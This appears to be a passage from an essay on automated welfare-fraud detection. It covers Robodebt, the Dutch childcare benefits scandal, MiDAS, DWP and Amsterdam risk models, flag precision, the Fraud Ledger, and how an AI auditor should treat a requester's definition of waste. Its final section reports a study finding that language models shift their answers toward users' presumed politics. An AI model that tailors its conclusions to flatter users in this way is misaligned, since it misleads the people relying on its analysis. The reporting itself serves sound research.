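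The target also helps to explain why the letters had no telephone number. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and every call would have cost money. According to the excerpts from Holmes's report, the people in charge judged success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. A false debt that someone paid without arguing would count as a success on both measures, while a payslip that disproved a debt would reduce the savings. Managers therefore had little reason to ask how many debts were wrong.

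Ministers presented the scheme as protecting taxpayers. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The same budget package seconded police officers to a task force on welfare fraud, and ministers often mentioned the two measures together. Checking declared earnings against tax records was not improper, and a government may decide to collect more of what people owe. But a dispute over how generous welfare should be does not affect whether the woman in the example earned A$1,000 in a fortnight when she was out of work. Holmes opened her overview with her own strong views on welfare policy, but a reader who disagrees with them can still accept her account of the arithmetic and the law.

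### What happened to the legal warnings

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be unlawful because the legislation required actual fortnightly income. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, Holmes found no evidence that the department passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But the department did repeatedly raise the need for new legislation in January and February 2015.

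That month, Morrison was briefed that the plan would need a change in the law, and on 20 February he agreed that the two departments should work on it. But by 3 March, a draft proposal for cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. The draft did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Holmes noted that a lawful version would have required Parliament to change retrospectively the basis on which people had already received benefits, which would certainly have met opposition.

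The scheme nearly ended in early 2017, after newspapers ran many stories about people billed for money they did not owe. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, began an inquiry. The policy department then obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that officials could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. The department gave the Ombudsman this advice and withheld its earlier advice. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials handed it over and falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted him in response to critics.

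Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where recipients could challenge decisions, ruled that some of the debts were unfounded because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. Human Services did not appeal, but reworked the individual cases and kept averaging, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm also advised, in draft, that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked for a final version.

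Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November, nearly five years after the first legal warning, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis. The court then made a declaration to the same effect as the Solicitor-General's advice.

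### What Robodebt cost

*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimated that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It found that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Holmes gave slightly different totals, with A$746 million repaid to some 381,000 people and A$1.751 billion in debts written off.

Recipients also brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020 on the day the trial was due to start. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation for around 400,000 people, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. More than half received less than A$300, and a quarter received less than A$50. After the royal commission revealed how much officials had known, the claimants' lawyers went back to court, and in September 2025 the government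 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Money magazine also puts the scheme's cost to government agencies at A$971 million, more than half of what it was supposed to save.

Holmes knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. She found that the departments might review a person's case after such a death, but did not review the scheme as a whole.

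Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal body. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials in the policy department while they were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, an official in the policy department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It also found that the other four, including Morrison, who later became prime minister, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

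### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch scandal began with a benefit that reimburses parents for part of their childcare costs. In 2021, the state covered between a third of the cost for high-income families and 96% for some low-income families (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). The tax office pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards, so an honest family can easily get something slightly wrong and end up owing money.

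During the 2010s the tax office applied a much stricter rule to families whose paperwork or payments were incomplete. It could take back the whole benefit and stop future payments if a signature was missing from the contract with the childcare provider, or if a parent paid their own share late or only in part.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the state covers 90%, or €10,800. The parent owes the remaining €1,200 but pays only €1,000. A proportionate rule would cover 90% of the €11,800 the provider received, so the parent would repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent would repay €10,800, sixty times as much, even though the child attended the nursery all year.

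The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law for years, until it ruled in October 2019 that the tax office could award a benefit in proportion to what parents had paid. Before that ruling, officials who demanded the full amount were applying the law as the courts understood it, and parents who appealed were likely to lose.

The size of the debt could then become evidence against the parent. Once officials had labelled someone a fraudster, they assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence if the person had received more than €10,000 a year in benefit or owed more than €3,000. Nobody checked whether the assumption was true, and it prevented the parent from repaying in instalments. The parent in the example who fell €200 short would be over both limits, mostly because the rule had turned a debt of €180 into one of €10,800. Poorer families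 were more exposed because the state covered more of their costs, so they had more to repay.

Amnesty International also describes a financial motive. The tax office had to show that its new fraud detection methods paid for themselves, which it could do by recovering enough money from alleged fraudsters. As in Australia, correcting a mistaken accusation would have made the programme look less successful.

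### How the tax office chose whom to investigate

From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk classification model to screen applications for childcare benefit. The model assigned points for several dozen risk factors and added them into a score. Developers had built it by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect, and it kept adjusting as new cases came in. An application scored higher if it more closely resembled those judged incorrect.

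The Dutch tax office automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant. A family's payments could be suspended just because its application was selected for this review. The civil servant received no information about why the score was high, but could label the applicant a fraudster for even a minor error.

This made the human check much weaker than it looked. A reviewer who knows only that the score is high can't check a specific concern, such as by asking the nursery about a jump in childcare hours, and has to look for anything that might be wrong. Under the all-or-nothing rule, almost any problem was enough to rule against the parents. The tax office also asked parents for more evidence, often without telling them what was missing or which information it thought was false.

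One of the risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher scores, all else being equal. The Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied that a model which scores citizens and non-citizens differently is scoring people by nationality, even if it does not distinguish Moroccans from Belgians. Amnesty seems plainly right. A benefits office may need to know someone's nationality or residence status to decide whether they qualify, but eligibility is a different question from whether they are likely to have filled in the form incorrectly.

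Officials also singled out applicants by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the tax office investigated all 6,047 applicants who held it. The alert concerned at most 2.5% of them.

A model that learns from past cases can also pick up an unintended bias. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants each submit a form, and 5% of the forms in each group contain errors. If officials check 100 of the Dutch forms and 400 of the foreign ones, they will find about 5 errors among the Dutch forms and 20 among the foreign ones. A model that treats every unchecked form as correct will learn that foreign applicants make four times as many mistakes. It will then send more of them for review, and the reviews will find more errors to learn from. It is unclear how much this affected the Dutch scores, but in *Principes voor profilering*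 (2026), the state commission on discrimination (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) warned that predictive models in general can pass on past patterns of selective checking. The report also cites a 2022 study by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which established that the tax office's methods hit people with a foreign background hard more often than others.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. Amnesty International also lists harsh rules, obstructed appeals and officials who ignored warnings. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the parents it selected would still have faced the same harsh rules.

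### The fall of the government and the call for a halt

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and in January 2021 the cabinet resigned. The cabinet admitted that the tax office had been more likely to investigate parents who were not Dutch or held a second nationality.

The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax office had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received that amount or more, according to Amnesty International. Payment was slow because the procedure was complicated and politicians kept changing their demands. Some families had lost their homes or jobs, or had separated, long before any money arrived.

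The Dutch scandal was one reason the government set up the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination and racism. On 7 May 2026 the commission called on public bodies to stop their current use of data-driven profiling, which selects people for checks by characteristics they share with others, and to limit its spread. It also pointed to the agency that pays student grants, which had apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination after students with a migration background proved more likely to face checks on where they lived. A rule that looks neutral can discriminate indirectly by falling more heavily on one group, so removing nationality from a model does not guarantee equal treatment.

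NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the proposal as a temporary halt to the profiling until safeguards are in place. The commission's own summary reads more like a call to give up the practice. If the government continues anyway, the commission asks it to prove first that a system has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects.

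The commission proposes checking people at random, or checking everyone, as an alternative. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the group behind the report, argues in the University of Amsterdam interview *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that nobody has convincingly shown profiling to be effective, and that research finds random sampling at least as good. The second claim can't hold for every system, since a profile that predicts errors better than chance will find more of them per check. But an office that checks only people with high scores can't tell whether its profile beats chance, because it never learns how many errors there are among people with low scores. Checking even a small random sample would help it find out.

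The government has said it will respond to this advice together with the commission's final report. In that report, published in June 2026, the commission complained that the government had not done enough to carry out earlier recommendations, according to NL Times' *State commission* (2026). The problem extends beyond the tax office. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the UWV, another Dutch benefits agency, which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had had the analysis since December, and the minister for social affairs called for a thorough investigation after journalists revealed it in October 2026.

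### How the two cases differ

Robodebt applied a rule that the law did not allow. Anyone who compared the method with the Social Security Act could have seen the problem, as the policy department's lawyers did in 2014. The Dutch tax office selected people unfairly, then held them to a harsh rule that the courts accepted. An auditor who asked only whether the repayment demands were lawful would have objected to Robodebt from the beginning but approved most of the Dutch demands until October 2019. This counts against the idea that an AI auditor can simply take its criterion from the law.

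The cases also failed at different stages. If the Australian department had chosen whom to review by lottery, averaging would still have produced false debts. If the Dutch tax office had used the proportionate rule all along, foreign parents would still have faced more investigations and more suspended payments, but a family that had made a small mistake would have owed €180. An audit therefore has to test how a system selects people separately from how it judges them, because a good result on one test is not evidence of a good result on the other.

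In both countries officials treated error as wrongdoing, although neither system could determine whether someone had meant to mislead. Human Services added its 10% penalty because it assumed that anyone with an averaged debt had failed to report a change in income, even though the debt itself might not exist. The Dutch tax office inferred intent from the amount of money involved. The size of a discrepancy may depend mostly on how the office calculated it, but a large one looks suspicious, which makes both inferences tempting.

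### Which lessons apply to language models?

Robodebt's central error was a division sum, and the Dutch model was a points system. A language model is very different from both, and in some respects better suited to this work. It can read payslips, bank statements and letters from employers, roughly as compliance officers did before Robodebt. It could also have read the Social Security Act and detected that the Act refers to fortnights while the tax data covers a year.

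Whether it would have mentioned this depends partly on the task. If a requester gives a model an annual income and a list of fortnightly declarations and tells it to calculate the overpayment, the model may well produce a neat table of averaged debts. The useful answer would be that the employer reported A$26,000 for the year, that the records do not show when the person earned it, and that nobody can calculate a debt without that information. Here the law defines the criterion precisely but the data only appears to match it, which may be harder to notice than the undefined criterion in the humanities grant prompts.

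An AI auditor also must not treat missing evidence as proof. In Australia, the government treated an unanswered letter as proof of a debt, much as the veterans' department's tool flagged the ceiling-lift contract because of blank fields. An unanswered letter or a blank field shows only that someone needs to look further. The office making the claim should remain responsible for doing so, since it can usually get records from an employer more easily than a former waiter can.

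Language models can give reviewers reasons, which the Dutch reviewers never received. This is an improvement only if the reasons are accurate and reviewers can check them. Some of the reasons given for the humanities grants were inaccurate. A reviewer of benefit claims needs to see which document the model relied on and which rule the claimant is suspected of breaking. For example, a civil servant can verify "Childcare hours rose from 20 to 60 in March, and there is no invoice for March" but not "high risk of inaccuracy".

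Removing nationality from the data is unlikely to be enough. A case file contains names, places of birth, addresses and letters in imperfect Dutch, and a language model can use all of them to infer nationality. It can also pick up bias from the examples in its prompt, much as the Dutch model could from its training data. If an agency uses twenty past fraud cases as examples of suspicious files, and its inspectors mostly investigated immigrants, the model may learn to flag immigrants.

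What happens after a flag is mostly outside the model's control. Dutch families lost their payments as soon as the model selected them, before anyone had read their file. Improving the model's accuracy wouldn't make this safe, because some flags will always be wrong and a family can miss its rent while it waits for a review. If a flag only sends a file to someone for review, a mistake takes up some of the office's time but doesn't harm the family.

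Faster analysis could make this last problem worse. Human Services went from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 notices a week, and it had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with the people who got in touch. A language model could prepare cases even faster and help staff answer the replies. But recipients would still have to find old payslips and persuade former employers to help, which would take them as long as it did in 2016. An agency that uses an AI auditor therefore needs to limit new cases to the number it can investigate properly itself.

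## How much does a fraud flag prove?

An agency that wants to investigate every case properly needs to know what share of an AI auditor's flags will turn out to be right, which is called the auditor's precision. Precision can be low even when the auditor rarely makes a mistake, because most claims are honest.

### The arithmetic of rare fraud

Suppose an office receives 100,000 benefit claims and 1% are fraudulent (the base rate). That makes 1,000 fraudulent claims and 99,000 honest ones. The AI auditor catches 80% of the fraud (its detection rate), so it flags 800 fraudulent claims. It also wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims (its false flag rate), which adds another 4,950. Of its 5,750 flags, 800 are correct, a precision of about 14%, so about six in seven flagged claims are honest.

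With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false flag rate *f*, the general formula is:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The supplier of this system could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,850 of the 100,000 claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate. The table shows what changes the precision.

| Base rate | Detection rate | False flag rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
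|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 800 | 792 | 50% |
| 15% | 80% | 5% | 12,000 | 4,250 | 74% |

Cutting the false flag rate raises the share of flags that are correct much more than catching every fraudster does, which barely changes it. But the false flag rate has to fall below 1% before even half the flags are right. The last row shows the same auditor as the first, working on a programme under heavy attack from fraudsters, and most of its flags are correct. How much a flag proves therefore depends on how common fraud is in the programme as well as on the quality of the tool.

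Even at 14% precision, a flagged claim is 14 times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random. That is a good reason to review it first, but not enough reason to stop paying it. A second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first, would keep 640 of the 800 true flags and only about 248 of the false ones. This would raise precision to 72%, but it would also miss 160 fraudulent claims that the first check caught. An employer's pay records could serve as the second check. Having the same model reread the same file probably wouldn't work, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

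### Four real systems

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS compared claimants' records with their employers', sent a questionnaire to people whose records differed, and could record a finding of fraud if they did not reply within ten days. It sometimes spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings. Penalties could reach four times the disputed sum.

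The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and found that 85% were wrong. That is a precision of 15%, close to the first row of the table. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have received too much money by mistake. Michigan stopped the fully automatic decisions in 2015, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by claimants.

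Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses risk scores to choose which claims to check. Its scoring of housing benefit claims did better than MiDAS, but fell well short of what the department expected. In a pilot, 64% of the claims flagged as high risk involved the wrong amount. In the three years after the launch, only 34% to 37% did, according to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and the Guardian published in 2024. About 200,000 people with correct claims went through a review. These percentages count any wrong payment, so the share involving fraud must have been lower.

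The DWP also uses a machine-learning model to flag requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Its internal analysis, which became public in December 2024, found that the model selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said a staff member always makes the final decision, and it kept using the model.

Amsterdam tried harder than most to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model was meant to help choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics that did not include nationality, gender or age. An early version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Developers reweighted the training data to correct this, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model was instead biased against Dutch citizens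 and women. In a joint investigation, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported that the model also did no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on. Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023 and let its caseworkers decide which applications to investigate.

The Dutch state's *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI) is harder to judge because the government kept most of it secret. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how the tax office, police, municipalities and other bodies could pool their data on residents. A separate bureau replaced names with codes, compared the data with a list of risk indicators, and restored the identities of people who looked suspicious. The ministry for social affairs then examined those cases further.

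The government gave a few examples of SyRI's indicators. One was a sharp rise in a bank balance within a year, which it took as a sign of hidden assets, though an inheritance would have the same effect. The government refused to disclose the full risk model, even to parliament, arguing that fraudsters would learn how to avoid it. Outsiders therefore could not work out how often SyRI's flags were wrong.

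In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to privacy. The judges accepted that fighting welfare fraud is important and that the state may use new technology to do it, but found that this law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the ruling depends on the circumstances of the case and does not invalidate other fraud detection systems. The government did not appeal or bring SyRI back. But in 2024 parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies and private companies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

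### What the models learned to predict

The calculation above assumes that somebody knows which past claims were fraudulent. Usually nobody does, because fraud requires intent and few cases reach a court. Developers therefore train their models on a substitute they can observe, called a label. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that the DWP's label was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which covers honest mistakes as well as lies.

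Suppose an office finds 100 inaccurate claims. In 20 the claimant lied, and in 80 the claimant misunderstood a question or forgot to report a change in working hours. A fraud model trained on all 100 learns mostly from honest mistakes. People whose health, hours or household change often have more to report and so more to get wrong, and the model will tend to flag them. The office won't notice the problem if it tests the model against the same kind of record, because the test also counts every flagged mistake as a success.

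Labels also depend on whom officials investigated, as in the Dutch childcare case, and on how much money must be at stake before they investigate. Officials at one US inspector general's office told GAO that they generally open certain contract fraud investigations only if the contract is worth at least $2 million and the suspected loss is at least $500,000. For some types of direct assistance, the threshold is $30,000. A model trained on that office's cases would have few examples of small contract frauds, however common they are.

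Coston proposes a statistical test for this problem. The tester chooses the outcome the model is supposed to predict and another it must not be predicting, such as race. The tester then adjusts the model's scores to fit each outcome, so that a difference in base rates doesn't distort the comparison, and measures the size of the prediction errors on both. The model passes only if its errors on the intended outcome are smaller by more than chance would explain. When Coston tried this on university admissions, the model passed when the other outcome was gender but not when it was race.

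For a benefits model, the forbidden outcome could be honest error. The office would need cases in which an investigator had looked into intent. These are expensive to collect, but the office wouldn't need enough of them to train a model. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the model detects fraud, and Coston treats a failure as inconclusive. Still, the office should not call the model a fraud detector if it predicts honest error and lying equally well.

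A general-purpose language model may not have been trained on an agency's past cases, so it doesn't inherit their labels directly. But the text it was trained on still affects which claims it flags as suspicious, and nobody knows how often it wrongly flags housing claims until someone measures it.

### How much fraud goes undetected?

An office can avoid false flags by flagging almost nobody, but then fraudsters keep the money. During the pandemic, US programmes often let applicants certify their own identity and eligibility to get help out quickly. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimates unemployment insurance fraud between April 2020 and May 2023 at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the total paid out. If a similar share of claims was fraudulent, even the mediocre auditor in the table would have been right about most of the people it flagged.

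GAO also estimated that the whole federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, about 3% to 7% of its spending commitments. It collected data for 2018 to 2022 from 12 agencies that account for about 90% of those commitments. The data covered fraud established by a court or similar process, and detected cases of suspected fraud. GAO then extrapolated to undetected fraud using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs.

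In a much simpler version of GAO's simulation, investigators have proven $1 billion of fraud, and experts think the undetected amount is two to eight times as large. A computer repeatedly picks a random multiplier from that range and calculates the total fraud. If every multiplier is equally likely, the middle 90% of the totals run from $3.3 billion to $8.7 billion. GAO's range is also the middle 90% of its results. The simulation shows how much uncertainty about the inputs affects the total, but not whether the experts chose the right multipliers. GAO acknowledges that its estimate is sensitive to its assumptions.

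Under President Biden, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) disputed the estimate. It objected that GAO had used a simulation instead of adding up losses programme by programme. It also found the result implausible because large parts of the budget, such as interest on the national debt, seemed to carry little or no risk of fraud, so the rate in the rest would have to be very high. For example, if half of all spending were free of fraud, an overall rate of 7% would mean 14% in the other half, about the same as in pandemic unemployment aid.

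GAO replied that OMB had no data showing which spending was safe, and that the confirmed cases OMB preferred to count are only a small part of all fraud. OMB had also applied the percentages to individual programmes, which GAO had warned readers not to do. OMB's point about debt interest is reasonable, but it counts mainly against the top of the range, which GAO associates with high-risk conditions like those of the pandemic. The bottom of the range would still be a huge loss. Neither end can serve as the base rate for a particular programme, so an AI auditor that used 7% in the formula for school grants would be making the number up.

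Estimates for a single programme can differ just as widely. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which issued pandemic loans, thought fraudsters had probably obtained about $36 billion of its emergency money. Its own inspector general put potentially fraudulent loans at $200 billion. Better data would narrow such gaps, but all three of GAO's recommendations for improving fraud data and estimates were still open in spring 2026.

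Agencies can prevent some fraud without risk scores. GAO's *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government*, from September 2026, urges Congress to end self-certification and get more agencies to use Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that checks recipients against several databases before they are paid. Only 4% of federal programmes use it fully. A database can also be wrong, but a record that an applicant has died is evidence about that applicant, whereas a risk score mostly reflects how similar people behaved.

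### Suspected and proven sums

In August 2026 the White House launched *The Fraud Ledger* (2026), a website with running totals from a fraud task force led by Vice President JD Vance. Its largest total, "fraud uncovered", is an estimate agencies made by analyzing data, which makes it a sum of flags in the terms used here. The Center Square reported a total of $229.9 billion at the launch, and Bureaucracy Times' *The Fraud Ledger's Favorite Verb Is Recovered* (2026) put it at $260.7 billion by early December.

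Vance has presented the estimate as established fact, saying in September, "We found $250 billion of fraud." Political Wire's *White House Claim of $250 Billion in Fraud Questionable* (2026) quotes the remark from the New York Times, which found that some of the task force's numbers were overstated or vague and relied on temporary pauses in funding and on cases from long before Trump's second term.

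In September, the newsletter GovIntegrity tried to trace the figures in *The White House's New Fraud Ledger Doesn't Add Up* (2026). Half of the total, $122.9 billion, came from the SBA, and GovIntegrity could find no published method behind that amount. The inspector general had already estimated $200 billion of potential loan fraud in 2023, so the SBA may have found new fraud or may have counted some of the old suspicions again.

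The ledger's "fraud enforced" total is supposed to cover money recovered through indictments, settlements and penalties. The SBA reported $22.6 billion under this heading. Nearly all of it seems to be 562,000 suspect or overdue loans, worth $22.2 billion, that the agency had sent to the Treasury for collection, which doesn't mean the money was recovered. Those loans would make up more than a third of the $59.1 billion the whole government then claimed to have enforced.

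The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, announced on 25 August that it had uncovered more than $13 billion in "suspected fraud" by contractors since March. It said it had used contract data, public reporting and information from inspectors general, and was referring suspects to investigators. But GSA did not name the contractors, give the number of cases or explain how it had calculated the sum, MeriTalk reported.

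GSA's announcement linked to a Breitbart article with examples. According to Washington Technology's *GSA claims $13 billion in suspected fraud* (2026), the examples involved about $117 million in alleged fraud, less than 1% of the $13 billion, and the companies had settled for $29 million. All of the examples predated the task force. They also differ in what they prove. Broadway Electric and its subsidiary Cornerstone admitted to a scheme for winning contracts reserved for small businesses, including those owned by disabled veterans. Sierra Nevada Corp. paid $7.75 million to settle conflict-of-interest allegations, with no finding of liability.

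The task force's vice-chairman explained the gap between its totals in the Washington Examiner's *White House plans broader anti-fraud crackdown ahead of midterm elections*, where he said it had uncovered much more fraud than it had stopped because a lot of work remained. Investigations take years, and much of the $13 billion may turn out to be fraud. But without seeing the method or the cases, nobody outside GSA can tell whether the precision is closer to 14% or 90%. Adding up the value of flagged contracts doesn't help, because a false flag on a large contract adds more to the total than a true flag on a small one.

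### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Agencies usually answer worries about false flags by saying that a person makes the final decision. Michigan's figures suggest that this helps, but not enough. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 fraud findings from the MiDAS period, and 44% of those were wrong, compared with 85% of the findings that the computer made alone. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference.

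Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's advice too much. The evidence that officials have this bias is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare scandal, which may have made them more careful.

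*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results from real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them, while the Dutch childcare reviewers had nothing comparable to check a high score against.

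In the example of 100,000 claims, a reviewer has to reject six out of seven flags to decide correctly. One who confirms every true flag and half of the false ones would accuse 2,475 honest people along with the 800 fraudsters. An office can test its reviewers by mixing some unflagged files into the queue and marking them as flagged. If the reviewers report fraud in those files almost as often as in the rest, they are probably relying on the flag instead of the evidence.

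## Should the AI apply the requester's own definition of waste?

The law defines fraud, so a reviewer can test a fraud flag against the evidence. To test a waste flag, the reviewer first has to know whose definition of waste the AI auditor used. The simplest rule would let the requester choose the definition. The council member who opposes air monitoring would then see the whole contract listed as waste, while a colleague who supports monitoring would see only the thirty missing monitors.

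### The case for deferring to the requester

Any list of waste depends on someone's values, and elected officials have a strong claim to supply them. Voters choose between candidates partly on what the government should pay for, and a minister who campaigned against crop subsidies has won the right to try to cut them. If the minister asked a civil servant which grants in a file support crops, the civil servant would make the list regardless of their own views on farming. An AI auditor should probably do the same.

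Campaigners and citizens have no mandate, but they don't need one to argue for their opinions. A taxpayers' group that publishes a list of grants it considers foolish is taking part in politics, and so is a peace group that lists weapons it thinks the country shouldn't buy. An AI auditor that finds examples for both is doing ordinary research.

Rejecting the requester's definition may also be worse, because the AI auditor would have to get its values from somewhere else, most likely its training and the company that made it. A few unelected companies would then influence budget debates in thousands of offices. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives a similar reason for having the company's models follow instructions. If OpenAI trained them to obey only when an instruction fitted its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Refusing to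 call any approved programme wasteful would not be neutral either, since it would favour whoever got their programme into the budget first.

### What a mandate doesn't cover

Voters elected the council member, but they also elected the rest of the council, which voted for the monitors. The member's mandate allows them to argue against the programme but not to cancel it alone. An official who dislikes a purpose the legislature has funded generally has to win a vote or use a power the law already grants. DOGE lost the humanities case partly because it had no such power. An aide has an even weaker claim, because an AI auditor often can't tell whether the aide's definition is also the minister's.

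An official with full authority over a programme still can't decide the facts about it. Voters can give a government the power to end air monitoring, but that doesn't mean the county bought the monitors carelessly. A government that wants to end the programme can say that it disagrees with the aim. If it calls the programme "waste" instead, most people will hear a claim that officials mishandled the money, and that claim needs evidence.

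Suppose the council member publishes a report headed "AI audit finds $600,000 of waste". The report describes the thirty missing monitors, a solid finding worth $90,000. The other $510,000 rests only on the council member's opinion, but it looks just as solid because it is part of the same total. Some readers will also assume the total is politically neutral because an AI produced it.

The people whose spending is listed as waste never agreed to the requester's definition. If a family asks an AI system to treat all restaurant meals as waste, the family bears the consequences. But a grant holder accepted one set of conditions and may have hired staff relying on them. A definition written two years later couldn't have guided what the grant holder did. Being accused of waste can harm the grant holder even if the payments continue, since other funders may read the accusation.

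Taxpayers never individually agreed to the grant either, which is why legislatures vote on spending and agencies publish the terms. Their lack of individual consent supports changing the terms openly for future grants more than it supports judging old grants by new terms.

The AI auditor can address these objections without imposing its own politics. It can list the grants that match the requester's description and not call them waste. There is a persuasive case for letting requesters choose which grants to ask for, but the case for letting them decide what the auditor calls those grants is much less persuasive.

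### Would stating the definition be enough?

Someone who thinks the AI should defer to the requester's definition could accept all this and require the requester to publish the definition with the results. "Grants that our campaign considers wasteful because they fund diversity training" describes the campaign's opinion and the grants' content, and a reader can check both. When the results are published as opinion, disclosing the definition probably answers most of the complaint about deception.

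Applying the requester's definition works only while the definition stays with the list. If someone copies the list into a spreadsheet with a column headed "waste" and a colleague adds up the column, the total can reach a minister without the definition. It helps to put the definition in the label, such as "funds diversity training", so that it is copied along with the list.

A requester can also state a definition openly but leave it vague. If waste means "spending on ideology", the AI auditor has to decide whether a civics course or a course on free-market economics counts as ideology. Those decisions bring back the AI's own politics, which the requester's definition was supposed to keep out.

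Openness also does little for those who lose the money. A museum may know that its grant ended because an official considers museums wasteful, but the official may have had no power to end the grant, and the museum may have had no chance to reply. President Trump's order against DEI grants was public from the first day, and the judge still found the humanities cuts unlawful.

### When the model guesses the definition

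Many requesters won't supply a definition and will just type something like "list the wasteful grants in this file". The AI auditor may still have clues to their views, such as a user profile that mentions a conservative think tank or a complaint about diversity grants the week before. If it infers a definition from those clues, it is attributing an opinion to the requester, and the arguments for deference don't cover that. An official's mandate, for example, covers the official's own decisions, but not a definition that software infers from the official's party. The requester also can't correct the inferred definition if they never see it.

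Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how readily models make such guesses. They used an OpenAI model to write 450 questions about US policy on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each question came with a short invented news item containing evidence for both left-wing and right-wing positions. In one, stricter air-quality rules brought 22% more investment in new renewable energy projects but raised manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. The researchers then asked thirteen models to comment on each item in no more than 200 words.

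The researchers varied two cues separately. Some prompts described the user's political group, one of nine that the Pew Research Center identified in the American public in 2021. Some contained a first-person opinion on the issue. Each prompt had four versions: neither cue, the group only, the opinion only, or both. Three language models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

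All 13 models shifted toward the user's presumed politics when the prompt named only the group. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted the most, by up to 9 points toward conservative users and 7 points toward progressive ones. The table shows the gap between each model's scores for right-leaning and left-leaning cues. A negative number means the model moved away from the user's opinion.

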